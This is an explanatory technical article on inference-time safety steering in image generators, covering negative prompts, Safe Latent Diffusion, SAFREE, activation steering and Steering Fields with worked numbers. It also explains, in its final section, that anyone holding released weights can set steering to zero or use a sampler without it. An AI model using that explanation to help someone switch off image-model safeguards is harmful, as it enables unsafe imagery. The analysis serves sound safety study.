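# Inference-time steering as a safeguard in image generators: hosted services and released weights

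## What happens when an image is sampled, and who controls that step?

Text-to-image generators such as Midjourney, Nano Banana, Flux, Stable Diffusion and Qwen-Image turn a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. Because these collections include nudity, violence and hate imagery, the generators can produce such material too. They can also imitate a particular artist closely enough to raise copyright objections, as Kim and Qi (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

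The problem does not seem to be getting smaller as models improve. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (*No Safe Dose*, 2026) ran one set of prompts through 17 downloadable models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. Nine in ten of the prompts were adversarial, so the trend reflects how the models respond to such prompts more than what an ordinary user sees.

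Inference-time steering is one of several ways to hold back unwanted content. Inference means running a trained model, and steering means pushing the image away from an unwanted concept as it forms, without changing the model itself. How well this works depends partly on the technique and partly on who runs the steering code.

### From noise to picture

Faisal (2026) notes in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* that most widely used open-weight image models, whose files anyone can download, are diffusion models. Flow models work in nearly the same way. Both have a text encoder, a large network that makes predictions, a scheduler that acts on them, and a decoder.

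The text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP, a model that matches captions to pictures. Newer systems use much larger encoders that handle both language and images. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes an encoder built on the team's own vision-language model, Qwen3-VL.

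The picture begins as random noise in a latent, a grid of numbers smaller than the picture's grid of pixels. Working directly on pixels is slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that producing 50,000 images that way takes about five days on a single high-end graphics card. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture into a latent and expand it again, and then did all the repeated work on the latent. Stable Diffusion shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side by a factor of sixteen.

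To train the main network, developers take the latent of a real picture, mix in a known amount of random noise, and adjust the network until it predicts that noise well from the noisy latent and the caption's embeddings. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict how much of it is noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats. After the last step, the decoder turns the clean latent into pixels in one pass. The program needs many small steps because predicting all the noise at once is extremely hard, as *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) explains.

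Flow models change what the network predicts. In the version that Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) scaled up in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, a straight line joins each training picture x₀ to a sample of noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 the latent z_t is the clean picture and at t = 1 it is pure noise. Its rate of change along the line is ε − x₀, a velocity, and the network learns to predict this velocity from z_t. To make an image, the program starts at t = 1 and steps back towards zero:

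z_(t−Δ) = z_t − Δ·v(z_t, t, c)

where v is the predicted velocity, c the encoded prompt and Δ the size of the step. *Image Generation Models* (2026) gives the same procedure with time running in the opposite direction. If the path back were perfectly straight, one step would do. But many different pictures could lie behind the same noisy latent, and the network learns an average over them, so in practice the path bends and the program has to keep asking.

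A steering method can intervene at each sampling step. The full Qwen-Image-2.0 model takes 40 steps. Its developers also trained a faster version to imitate the full model in four steps, which leaves far fewer chances to adjust the image.

### The weights and the code that calls them

A generator therefore has two parts, the weights and the sampler. The weights are the learned numbers inside the text encoder, the main network and the autoencoder, and a saved copy of them is called a checkpoint. The sampler is ordinary code that draws the starting noise, then at each step calls the network, processes its output and updates the latent.

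Hugging Face's *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers*, a tutorial for the company's widely used Diffusers library, shows how easily a model's trained networks can be separated from the code that controls sampling. It loads Stable Diffusion's three networks from separate folders, replaces the default scheduler with another, and writes the whole sampling loop in about a dozen lines. The scheduler, which calculates how far to move the latent at each step, has no trainable weights.

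The loop also contains the most important adjustment in everyday use, classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* as a way to trade variety for quality. At each step the sampler obtains two predictions from the same network, one with the prompt and one without, and combines them:

ε̃ = ε(z_t, ∅) + s·[ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

The term ε(z_t, ∅) is the unconditional prediction, meaning the noise the network predicts when the prompt is blank. The term ε(z_t, c) is the prediction given the prompt. Their difference is the prompt's contribution at this step, and the guidance scale s multiplies it. With s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with s = 1 the sampler uses the prompted prediction unchanged. Larger values deliberately go past the prompted prediction. For example, if the blank prediction for one number in the latent is 0.20 and the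 prompted one is 0.24, then s = 7.5, the value in the Hugging Face tutorial, gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. Ho and Salimans wrote the rule as (1 + w)·ε(z_t, c) − w·ε(z_t, ∅), which is equivalent when s = 1 + w. Flow models can apply the same rule to velocities instead of noise.

The theoretical argument for overshooting assumes perfect predictions. The difference between the two predictions would then point towards latents that a classifier would more readily match to the prompt, so multiplying it would make the image a more emphatic example of what the user asked for. Ho and Salimans note that real networks do not meet this assumption exactly and that the difference need not correspond to any actual classifier, so the justification for overshooting is mostly that it works in practice.

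Guidance works only if the network has learned to predict without a prompt, so developers blank the caption at random during training, one time in ten for Qwen-Image-2.0. Guidance also takes more computing time because it doubles the number of network evaluations per step, as Jensen and Sadat (2025) note in *Efficient Distillation of Classifier-Free Guidance using Adapters*. They train small add-on networks to reproduce its effect in a single evaluation, which moves guidance from the sampler into the weights.

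By default, though, guidance is part of the software rather than the model files. In the newer, modular version of the Diffusers library, described in Hugging Face's *Guiders*, the software creates the guidance component when it starts up, and the model's index file does not normally list it. Someone who downloads a checkpoint gets the network that makes both predictions, but the rule for combining them comes with whatever software that person runs. This matters for safety because the arithmetic that pushes an image towards a prompt can also push it away from something else, which is the idea behind Safe Latent Diffusion.

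### Four places to put a safeguard

Developers can act before sampling starts by filtering the training data. Qwen-Image-2.0's developers, for instance, removed sexual and other inappropriate pictures in the first stage of training. Friedrich and colleagues measured the effect of such filtering by training the same model several times on collections in which the unsafe share ranged from zero to 9.6%, then generating 10,000 images with each version. The version trained on the largest unsafe share produced unsafe images 26.4% of the time, and the version trained on none still did so 16.6% of the time. Filtering helps, but a model can apparently still combine safe elements into an unsafe image.

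A developer who already has a trained model can edit its weights, which many researchers call concept erasure. Kim and Qi describe two main methods. Fine-tuning trains the network further until its prediction for, say, "Van Gogh" matches what the original network predicted for "artist". Closed-form editing calculates new weights directly, without further training, for the layers through which the prompt enters the network. Both methods produce a new checkpoint, and everyone who loads it gets the edit. Editing may also make images worse, including harmless ones, according to *When Safety Collides* (2026).

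The next step is steering, in which the sampler can alter the encoded prompt, the network's predictions or the values inside the network. It makes these changes anew for each image and leaves the checkpoint unchanged. Kim and Qi also count these methods as concept erasure, but it is clearer to reserve that term for lasting changes to the weights.

The remaining safeguards are filters that can refuse a prompt before sampling begins and classifiers, such as Stable Diffusion's safety checker, that can withhold a picture afterwards. *SafeEditor* (2025) proposes a gentler alternative to withholding, in which another model revises the finished picture over several rounds.

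Steering and checks run in the software around the checkpoint, so they happen only if the person running that software allows them. The effects of data filtering and weight edits are stored in the checkpoint itself, so every copy includes them.

### Who runs the sampler

The German company Black Forest Labs sells and releases image models under all the usual arrangements. Its November announcement, *FLUX.2* (2025), covered most of them.

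| Deployment | Who runs the sampler | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's hosted service | The developer | The prompt, and any settings the developer exposes |
| Another company hosting released weights | That company | The prompt, and any settings that company exposes |
| Released checkpoint | Nobody, until someone downloads it | Everything, once downloaded |
| Local pipeline | The user | Everything |

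In the developer's own service, users send requests and receive pictures. They may get some control over sampling. The FLUX.2 [flex] version, for example, lets customers set the number of steps and the guidance scale. But the developer chooses which settings to offer, and can keep users from changing a safety setting.

Seven other companies, among them Replicate and Cloudflare, offered access to the downloadable FLUX.2 [dev] at launch. Each holds the weights and runs its own sampler, so its users are as constrained as users of the developer's service, but by that company's rules. The chip maker NVIDIA offers a smaller model from the same family. In *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, NVIDIA refers to its own guardrails that act before and after generation, and in *flux 2 klein 4b* it tells users to add content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls themselves. Some hosts do less.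 Schramowski and colleagues tested the image site lexica.art with examples that Stable Diffusion's safety checker withholds, and the site produced the images, apparently without restriction.

A released checkpoint is a file of model weights that produces no images until someone loads it. The developer sets the weights and can publish recommended code with them, but whoever downloads the file decides which code to run. Such releases are routine. For example, the Chinese company MiniMax released the weights of its H3-Image model in November 2026, as TechNode reported in *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images* (2026).

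Whether a checkpoint ends up in a local pipeline, on a machine the user controls, depends a good deal on hardware. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, that model fits in about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it can run on a gaming computer. The reference setup for the image model whose weights NVIDIA released on 25 November 2026 uses four data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), so few people will run that model at home. It also doesn't use diffusion. It builds a picture token by token, much as a language model builds a sentence, so the formulas above do not describe it, but its weights are still separate from the code that calls them.

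### Three kinds of user

Some users want only safe images but may get unsafe ones by accident, and estimates of how often this happens differ widely. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of 50 countries, each followed by the word "body", and a classifier found explicit nudity in 35% of the images on average and in over 75% of those for Japan. Friedrich and colleagues found only about 1% unsafe images under safe prompts, regardless of how many unsafe pictures the model had trained on. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Schramowski and colleagues chose an ambiguous phrase to expose bias in a model trained on barely filtered web data, while Friedrich and colleagues trained their own models mainly on synthetic pictures. Accidents are evidently a much bigger problem for some models than for others.

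A different user wants an unsafe image from a hosted service but can change only the prompt, not the sampler. This user can rephrase, hint, or search for odd strings of text that get past the safeguards.

The third user also wants unsafe images, and holds the weights. This person can choose the sampler, change it, or train the network further.

Steering has a different task for each kind of user. For users who want safe images, in any deployment, it needs to prevent accidents without spoiling the pictures. Against someone who can only enter text, it is judged by how often prompts get past a sampler that the service controls. Someone who holds the weights can choose not to run steering, so it is hard to see at first what it could do against them. The central questions are therefore how far inference-time steering can protect anyone once a developer has released the weights, whether changes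 to the weights themselves would hold up better, and how much steering is worth to a service that keeps control of the sampler.

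## How do guidance, embedding projection and activation steering remove a concept?

The simplest way to suppress a concept with classifier-free guidance is to replace the usual blank prompt with a description of that concept.

### Negative prompts

To keep the formulas short, let ε_∅ be the blank prediction, ε_c the prompted one, and ε_u the network's prediction with a description of the unwanted concept. In this shorthand, ordinary guidance with scale s is

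ε̃ = ε_∅ + s·(ε_c − ε_∅)

A negative prompt replaces the blank prediction with the unwanted one:

ε̃ = ε_u + s·(ε_c − ε_u)

The sampler now starts from the unwanted concept and overshoots in the direction of the user's prompt.

As an example, a model might predict 0.10 for one number in the latent with a blank prompt, 0.30 with the user's prompt and 0.40 with the unwanted concept as the prompt. Both texts raise the number, so the user's prompt moves it part of the way towards the unwanted concept. With s = 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 1.60. Using the unwanted concept as a negative prompt gives 0.40 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.40) = −0.35. The user's prompt raised the number slightly less than the unwanted concept did, and guidance multiplies that small difference into a large move in the opposite direction.

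This substitution affects every number in the latent at every step, including numbers that have little to do with the concept, so the picture often changes a great deal. Users also write their own negative prompts, for example to avoid blurry pictures. Schramowski and colleagues point out that users would lose that tool if a safety system took over the negative prompt.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

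The same team's method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), keeps the blank prediction where it was and brings in the unwanted one as an extra term:

ε̃ = ε_∅ + s·(ε_c − ε_∅ − g)

g = k·(ε_u − ε_∅)

The difference ε_u − ε_∅ is the unwanted concept's contribution, just as ε_c − ε_∅ is the prompt's. The safety term g is a share k of the unwanted concept's contribution, and the sampler computes k separately for each number in the latent. When k is 0, the formula is ordinary guidance. When k is 1, the sampler subtracts the whole contribution, which in the example gives 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.65.

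That is further from the unwanted concept than the negative prompt's −0.35. With k = 1, the two blank predictions inside the bracket cancel, which leaves ε_∅ + s·(ε_c − ε_u). The negative prompt adds the same second term to ε_u instead of ε_∅, so the results differ by ε_u − ε_∅, or 0.30. At full strength, SLD is close to a negative prompt with a better starting point, and it mainly adds control over where and when the steering applies.

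A threshold τ controls where:

k = min(1, S·|ε_c − ε_u|) if ε_c − ε_u < τ

k = 0 otherwise

S is a safety scale, usually in the hundreds or thousands. In the example, ε_c − ε_u is −0.10, which is below a threshold of 0.01, so the steering applies. With S = 1,000, the product has a magnitude of 100, and the minimum caps it at 1.

Instead of this minimum, the paper's formula has a maximum, max(1, |φ|), where φ is S times the difference. The maximum is still there in Schramowski and colleagues' version for the 2023 CVPR conference. Yet they write that they clip the factor to avoid spoiling the image, and that this makes a very large S harmless. A maximum would keep the factor from falling below 1 but set no upper limit. In the example, k would be 100 and the guided prediction would be −223.4.

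The printed maximum is almost certainly a mistake, because the code supports the text. The paper refers readers to the Diffusers library for its implementation, where the method has its own pipeline. MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of that pipeline to another software framework, multiplies the absolute difference by the safety scale and caps the result at 1.

Because S is so large, k behaves much like a switch. At S = 1,000, it reaches 1 as soon as the two predictions differ by 0.001, so the result depends almost entirely on the threshold. Schramowski and colleagues call the threshold the most important setting and recommend values between 0 and 0.03.

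But the threshold is a fairly rough test, because it uses the signed difference and so can give a different result when the signs of all the predictions are flipped. Suppose the three predictions in the example were −0.10, −0.30 and −0.40. The prompt would be pulling the number towards the unwanted concept just as strongly as before, but ε_c − ε_u would be +0.10, which is above the threshold, so the sampler would not correct the number. Raising the threshold catches more of these cases but also changes more of the picture.

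### Warm-up and momentum

SLD has two further settings that control when it acts. One is a warm-up period, during which the sampler calculates the safety term but doesn't apply it. The first sampling steps fix the broad composition, so a strong push then could turn the image into a different one. Schramowski and colleagues recommend a warm-up of 5 to 20 steps, and never more than half of the total.

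Waiting has a drawback, since an unwanted element may already fill much of the picture when the warm-up ends. Momentum makes up for this by strengthening a push that keeps pointing the same way:

g_t = k·(ε_u − ε_∅) + r·ν_t

ν_(t+1) = b·ν_t + (1 − b)·g_t

Here t is the step number, ν is a running average of past safety terms that starts at zero, b sets how slowly the average changes, and r controls how much of it the sampler adds to the current safety term. The sampler also updates the average during the warm-up.

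Suppose the three predictions in the example stay the same from step to step, which real ones would not. With r = 0.3 and b = 0.4, momentum raises g from 0.30 to 0.354 at the next step, and g levels off near 0.43. A steady push grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r), so r = 0.5 would double it. After a ten-step warm-up, g is almost at its limit, and the first steered prediction is about −1.61 instead of −0.65. Momentum also continues to affect the predictions for a few steps after k drops to zero.

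Schramowski and colleagues combined the settings into four configurations:

| Configuration | Warm-up steps | Safety scale S | Threshold τ | Momentum share r | Averaging b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The weak configuration usually removes superficial blood but leaves severe injuries, and it may leave the nudity in an oil painting. Given a prompt for a nude, the medium configuration tends to produce something like a bikini, while the two stronger ones add more cloth until it resembles a dress. The maximum configuration often changes a picture about as much as a negative prompt does. This follows from the algebra, because nearly every number passes a threshold of 1.0 and k is then almost always 1.

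These values are for a sampler that takes around 50 steps. The fast version of Qwen-Image-2.0 takes four, so it would finish the picture before a ten-step warm-up ended. Anyone using SLD with such a model would have to choose new settings.

The unwanted concept is written as text. The default text lists about twenty terms, from "hate" and "nudity" to "theft" and "weapons", and an operator can add or delete terms without training anything. But the model makes a single prediction from the whole list, which covers many kinds of harm. *When Safety Collides* examines what happens when the directions for different categories diverge. The combined push may then not work very well for any of them.

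SLD also relies on the network having learned what the terms look like. If the training data had contained no nudity, the network's prediction for "nudity" would contain little for the sampler to subtract. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all such pictures from the training data, which puts SLD somewhat in conflict with data filtering.

### Filtering the encoded prompt

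Guidance corrects the model's predictions without changing the prompt. Embedding projection corrects the encoded prompt before it reaches the main network. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of embedding projection that selects, for each prompt, which words to alter and for how many sampling steps.

Embedding projection methods work with embeddings because prompts that only hint at an unsafe concept, or that use odd strings of text, easily get past a list of forbidden words. The text encoder places these prompts in the same space as openly unsafe phrases, so a program can compare them.

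The method starts with a handful of phrases for the unwanted concept. For nudity these include "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector of D numbers, and the vectors become the columns of a matrix C. Every vector that can be made by scaling and adding those columns belongs to the concept subspace. Any other vector splits into a part that lies in the subspace and a part at right angles to it. The projection matrix

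P_C = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

picks out the part inside, so multiplying by I − P_C, where I is the identity matrix, leaves the part outside.

The next job is to find the tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, that bring the prompt close to the concept. SAFREE leaves out each token in turn, averages the embeddings of the remaining ones into a vector p̄_i, and measures how much of that average lies outside the subspace:

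d_i = ‖(I − P_C)·p̄_i‖

If leaving out a token increases this length, the rest of the prompt is further from the concept, so the token was probably bringing the prompt closer to it. SAFREE flags token i when d_i is more than 1% above the average length for the other tokens.

In a two-dimensional example, the concept lies along the first axis, so only the second coordinate counts as outside its subspace. Two harmless tokens each have the embedding (0.1, 1.0), and a suspicious one has (1.0, 0.4). Leaving out either harmless token gives an average embedding of (0.55, 0.7), whose length outside the subspace is 0.7. Leaving out the suspicious token gives (0.1, 1.0), with a length of 1.0. Because 1.0 is above 0.707, which is 1% more than the average of the other two lengths, SAFREE flags the suspicious token and keeps the others. The test compares the tokens of a prompt with each other, so it may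 also flag tokens in a harmless prompt.

Yoon and colleagues don't delete the flagged tokens, since a gap in the prompt disturbs the words around it and makes the image worse. They replace each flagged embedding p with a projected one:

p_proj = P_I·(I − P_C)·p

The matrix I − P_C removes the part of the embedding that lies in the concept subspace. In the example, it turns (1.0, 0.4) into (0, 0.4). P_I then projects the result onto the space spanned by the prompt's own leave-one-out averages, so that the new embedding still fits the prompt. Unless the two spaces align, this second projection puts back a little of what the first removed, so the final embedding is only roughly at right angles to the concept.

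SAFREE also limits how long the filtered prompt stays in use. It compares the original embedding with the projected one by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and calculates a number of steps:

n = round(10·sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj)))

The sampler uses the filtered prompt up to step n and the original prompt after that. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A prompt that projection hardly changes is supposed to get less filtering than one it changes a lot.

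In practice, the number of steps varies little. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so the sigmoid's input runs from 0 to 2 and its output from 0.5 to about 0.88. The formula therefore gives five to nine steps, with seven for an embedding at right angles to the original. The token test is the main protection for harmless prompts, because if SAFREE flags nothing, the filtered prompt is identical to the original and the number of steps makes no difference.

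SAFREE also works inside the network, where it weakens some frequency components of the image features linked to the flagged tokens. Yoon and colleagues added this stage because unsafe content tends to appear in particular regions of a picture. The complete method therefore combines embedding projection with changes to internal values, which activation steering also makes.

### Adding a fixed vector

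A network computes a long series of intermediate values, called activations, on the way to each prediction. Activation steering changes some of them. The basic version needs two sets of prompts, one safe and one unsafe. Researchers run both through the generator, record the activations h at a chosen layer, and subtract the unsafe average from the safe one. During generation the sampler adds the resulting vector r at that layer:

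h' = h + α·r

where α is the steering strength.

If an activation averages 0.8 for unsafe prompts and 0.3 for safe ones, its entry in r is −0.5. With α = 1, adding r lowers a typical unsafe value to 0.3, as intended. But it also lowers a typical safe value from 0.3 to −0.2, which is outside the normal range for both groups. The vector is the same for every prompt, so it shifts the activations for a request for a bowl of fruit by the same amount as those for a request for a nude.

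Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of steering often makes harmless images worse and can fail to remove the harmful content. They illustrated why with artificial two-dimensional data. Adding a vector worked well when the safe and unsafe points formed two similar round clouds. When the clouds had the same centre but different shapes, one a horizontal oval and the other vertical, the difference between their averages was about zero, so the vector did nothing.

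They also tried a linear method that rescales each coordinate and then shifts it. It shrank a crescent-shaped cloud but could not unbend it. These drawings show only that simple steering can fail on awkward shapes. They don't show whether real activations, which have over a thousand dimensions, form such shapes.

### Conditioned Activation Transport

Chrabąszcz and colleagues' own method, published in March 2026, is called Conditioned Activation Transport. It replaces the fixed vector with a learned map and adds a gate that decides whether to use it:

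h' = h + α·G(h̄)·[T(h̄) − h̄]

A layer holds one activation vector for each position in the image, and h̄ is the average of these vectors. The map T takes an unsafe average to where a safe one would be, and the gate G is either 0 or 1. The sampler uses h̄ to calculate one shift and adds it at every position. If G is 0 at every layer and step, the output is exactly what the model would have produced without steering.

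The map is a small neural network that calculates a correction and adds it to its input. Its last layer starts with all its weights at zero, so before training the map changes nothing. Training then minimises

‖h_safe − T(h_unsafe)‖ + w·‖h_safe − T(h_safe)‖

The first part trains the map to turn an unsafe activation into its safe counterpart. The second, weighted by w, penalises changes to activations that were already safe, so the map learns to limit those changes even without a gate.

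This training requires matched examples. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 2,300 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless and a harmful version that are otherwise as similar as possible. In one pair, the harmless prompt describes a person setting up a hydroponic system in the kitchen to grow lettuce, and the harmful one describes a hidden room for growing marijuana. If the pairs were loosely matched, the map could easily learn an accidental difference, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes.

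For the gate, they measured how far an activation lies from the centre of the unsafe examples, allowing for how widely those examples spread in each direction. The measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D²(h̄) = (h̄ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h̄ − m)

where m is the average unsafe activation and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes the spread. The gate opens when D² is below a cut-off, for example the value that takes in 95% of the unsafe examples.

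Suppose the unsafe examples centre on (0, 0), with a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance, but their values of D² are 1 and 9. If the examples follow a bell-shaped distribution, the cut-off that includes 95% of them is about 6, so the gate opens for (3, 0) and stays shut for (0, 3). The gate covers an ellipse that matches the spread of the examples. An earlier method used a rectangular box, whose corners can include harmless prompts that the ellipse would leave out.

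There are more dimensions than unsafe examples, so the ordinary estimate of Σ has no inverse. Chrabąszcz and colleagues stabilise it by adding a multiple of the identity matrix. The ellipse is therefore an approximation, and its quality depends on how well the 2,300 pairs cover what users ask for.

The sampler rechecks the gate at each steered layer and each step. A prompt may produce an unsafe representation only deeper in the network, so a single check at the start could miss it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied the method to both Z-Image, a diffusion model, and Infinity, an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece from what it has already produced.

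### Steering with sparse features

A single activation usually takes part in representing many different things, which makes it hard to suppress one concept without disturbing others. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It has an encoder E that turns a vector of activations into a list of features, most of them zero, and a decoder D that rebuilds the activations from the list. Training minimises

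‖a − D(E(a))‖² + w·‖E(a)‖₁

where a is the vector to be rebuilt. The first part rewards accurate rebuilding. The second adds up the sizes of the features and so rewards using few of them. If training goes well, some features correspond to recognisable concepts, and a sampler can act on those alone.

In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (May 2026), Xue, Wang and colleagues used this idea in a method called SafeDIG. They designed it for diffusion transformers, the type of network in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and focused particularly on where in the network to steer.

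Such a model represents a harmful concept differently at different stages. In the text encoder, the concept is part of the prompt's meaning. In the middle of the network, it becomes attached to particular parts of the image, and towards the end it is mixed with texture and layout. Steering too early may miss features that form later, while late steering is powerful but more likely to disturb fine detail. Xue and colleagues found that steering in the middle layers often gave the best compromise.

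SafeDIG ranks the possible intervention positions before it trains any autoencoders. A position scores higher when the difference between safe and harmful activations matches both the text of the harm category and the image features, and when the planned change stays stable across examples and steps. It scores lower as the drawbacks of intervening there increase. SafeDIG then trains an autoencoder for the chosen position on the differences between activations from paired safe and harmful prompts.

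To cover a new kind of harm, Xue and colleagues keep the encoder fixed and retrain only the decoder on a few new examples. In their main test, they first trained the autoencoder on six categories, including violence and hate, and then adapted it to sexual content. This assumes that different kinds of harm share enough features for the old encoder to detect the new kind.

During generation SafeDIG uses one of two operations. Blend mixes the activation h with a version ĥ that the adapted autoencoder has rebuilt:

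h' = (1 − β)·h + β·ĥ

With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 the rebuilt version replaces the original. Repel keeps only the features marked as harmful, decodes them into ĥ_harm, and moves the activation away from the result:

h' = h − γ·(ĥ_harm − h)

For instance, if an activation is 0.50, the decoded harmful features give 0.80 and γ is 0.5, Repel moves the activation to 0.35. SafeDIG also limits the size of the change to keep the image coherent.

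Repel has no gate like the one in Conditioned Activation Transport. If no harmful feature is active, the decoder receives only zeros and returns a constant vector, and the formula still moves the activation away from that vector. Repel will therefore alter harmless images too, unless other code decides when to apply it. The paper's notation is also ambiguous because it uses the same letter for the safe-minus-harmful difference in training and for the activation that the sampler changes, although the sampler normally has only one prompt.

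### Steering Fields

Flow models allow a more direct approach, because the sampler can correct the predicted velocity itself. Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Fields*, published in September, ask what velocity would stay close to the one for the user's prompt, lean towards a safe alternative and keep away from the unwanted concept. They write these wishes as a single quantity to minimise:

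L(v) = ‖v − v_src‖² + μ·‖v − v_tar‖² − λ·‖v − v_away‖²

Here v_src is the velocity for the user's prompt, v_tar the velocity for the safe alternative and v_away the velocity for the unwanted concept. The weights μ and λ set the strength of the attraction to the safe alternative and the repulsion from the unwanted concept, respectively. For nudity, the average embedding of 50 "clothed" prompts represents the alternative, and the average embedding of 50 "nude" prompts represents the unwanted concept.

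Setting the derivative of L to zero gives

(v − v_src) + μ·(v − v_tar) − λ·(v − v_away) = 0

and solving for v gives the steered velocity:

v* = (v_src + μ·v_tar − λ·v_away) / (1 + μ − λ)

This is a minimum only if 1 + μ − λ is positive. The same result written as a correction to the original velocity is

v* = v_src + [μ/(1 + μ − λ)]·(v_tar − v_src) − [λ/(1 + μ − λ)]·(v_away − v_src)

If one coordinate has v_src = 0.30, v_away = 0.40 and v_tar = 0.10, then with μ = λ = 0.5 the denominator is 1 and the steered velocity is 0.30 + 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.15. Without a safe alternative, μ is 0 and the result depends heavily on λ. It is 0.20 at λ = 0.5 and −0.60 at λ = 0.9, because the denominator is then only 0.1. The safe alternative therefore both guides what the model draws instead and keeps the denominator from becoming too small, so the sampler can steer strongly away from the unwanted concept with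 less risk of an extreme result.

Ordinary activation steering turns out to be a special case. When μ and λ are equal, the denominator is 1 and the formula reduces to

v* = v_src + μ·(v_tar − v_away)

In Steering Fields the sampler recalculates the difference v_tar − v_away at every step, from the current latent. Now suppose that it used the same vector r every time:

v* = v_src + μ·r

This is the rule for adding a fixed vector, h' = h + α·r, applied to the velocity instead of a layer's activations. Each step of size Δ then moves the latent by an extra −Δ·μ·r. The step sizes add up to 1 over the whole run, so the total direct shift is −μ·r for every image. The shift affects later velocity predictions, but not the vector added to them.

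Equal weights also resolve an ambiguity in how Facchiano and colleagues define the steering difference. They first define it as target minus source, which follows from the general formula when λ = 0. When they compare their method with activation steering, they define it as target minus unwanted concept, which requires μ = λ.

Facchiano and colleagues argue for recalculating the direction during generation because the right correction changes as the image forms. Early on, the latent is mostly noise, while a fixed vector comes from averages that may not resemble it. They describe the recalculated direction as a better estimate by construction. It does follow the network's predictions exactly, but "clothed" and "nude" prompts may also differ in other ways, such as setting or pose, and recalculating doesn't remove those differences.

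Under the definitions used here, Steering Fields is a form of safety guidance because it changes the network's predictions and leaves its internal values alone. There is therefore no layer to choose, and the same formula works for any flow model that predicts a velocity from a prompt. SLD's formula is similar, but it has no safe alternative to move towards and uses thresholds instead of Steering Fields' balance between μ and λ.

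### The strength setting

The sampler applies all of these methods while it generates an image, and each has at least one numerical setting that controls its strength.

| Method | What the sampler changes | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | The starting prediction in guidance | The guidance scale, which also sets how closely the image follows the prompt |
| SLD | The guided prediction | Safety scale, threshold, warm-up and momentum |
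| SAFREE | The encoded prompt, and some image features | The margin for flagging tokens and the number of filtered steps |
| Conditioned Activation Transport | Activations in chosen layers | α, and the cut-off for the gate |
| SafeDIG | Activations at one chosen position | β for Blend, γ for Repel |
| Steering Fields | The velocity | μ and λ |

With a negative prompt, an operator can't weaken the steering without also weakening the user's prompt. The other methods have separate settings for steering strength. In Conditioned Activation Transport, for example, setting α to 0 restores the original activations, and in Steering Fields, setting both μ and λ to 0 restores the original velocity.

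Some of the methods have learned parameters of their own, such as the map in Conditioned Activation Transport and the autoencoder in SafeDIG. These have to be trained and stored alongside the generator, but they are separate files, and using them doesn't change the generator's checkpoint.

Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* documents the Diffusers pipeline for SLD. The program that requests an image can set the safety scale, threshold, warm-up and momentum in the same call as the prompt and the number of steps. If it omits these safety settings, the pipeline uses the medium configuration.

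## Why can anyone who holds the weights switch steering off?

In a local pipeline, the user controls the program that sets the steering strength and can set it to zero. This is possible because steering is applied by that program rather than built into the weights, not because of a flaw in SLD or the Diffusers library.

Steering changes only the sampler, so a developer who adopts SLD releases the same weights as one who doesn't. The network can still generate whatever it learned to generate, including the content that SLD steers away from.

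Setting the steering strength to zero turns the steered formula back into the ordinary one. If SLD's factor k is zero at every step, the safety term starts at zero. The running average behind the momentum also starts at zero and accumulates nothing, so the safety term stays at zero and only plain classifier-free guidance remains. From the same starting noise, the model makes the same picture it would have made without SLD. Replacing a negative prompt with the blank prompt has the same effect. Switching steering off doesn't reduce image quality, because steering never altered the network.

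The weights also work with any compatible sampler. The sampler must give the network the kind of latent and embeddings it was trained on and interpret the network's output correctly, as either noise or a velocity. The short loop in Hugging Face's tutorial does this, and common image software includes such a sampler. Someone who holds the weights therefore doesn't have to find the steering strength setting, because they can use software without one.

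Turning steering off therefore takes no training, data or special skill, so steering cannot constrain anyone who holds the weights and wants to turn it off. We cannot infer from this how many people will do so, and many users would rather have the safe picture.

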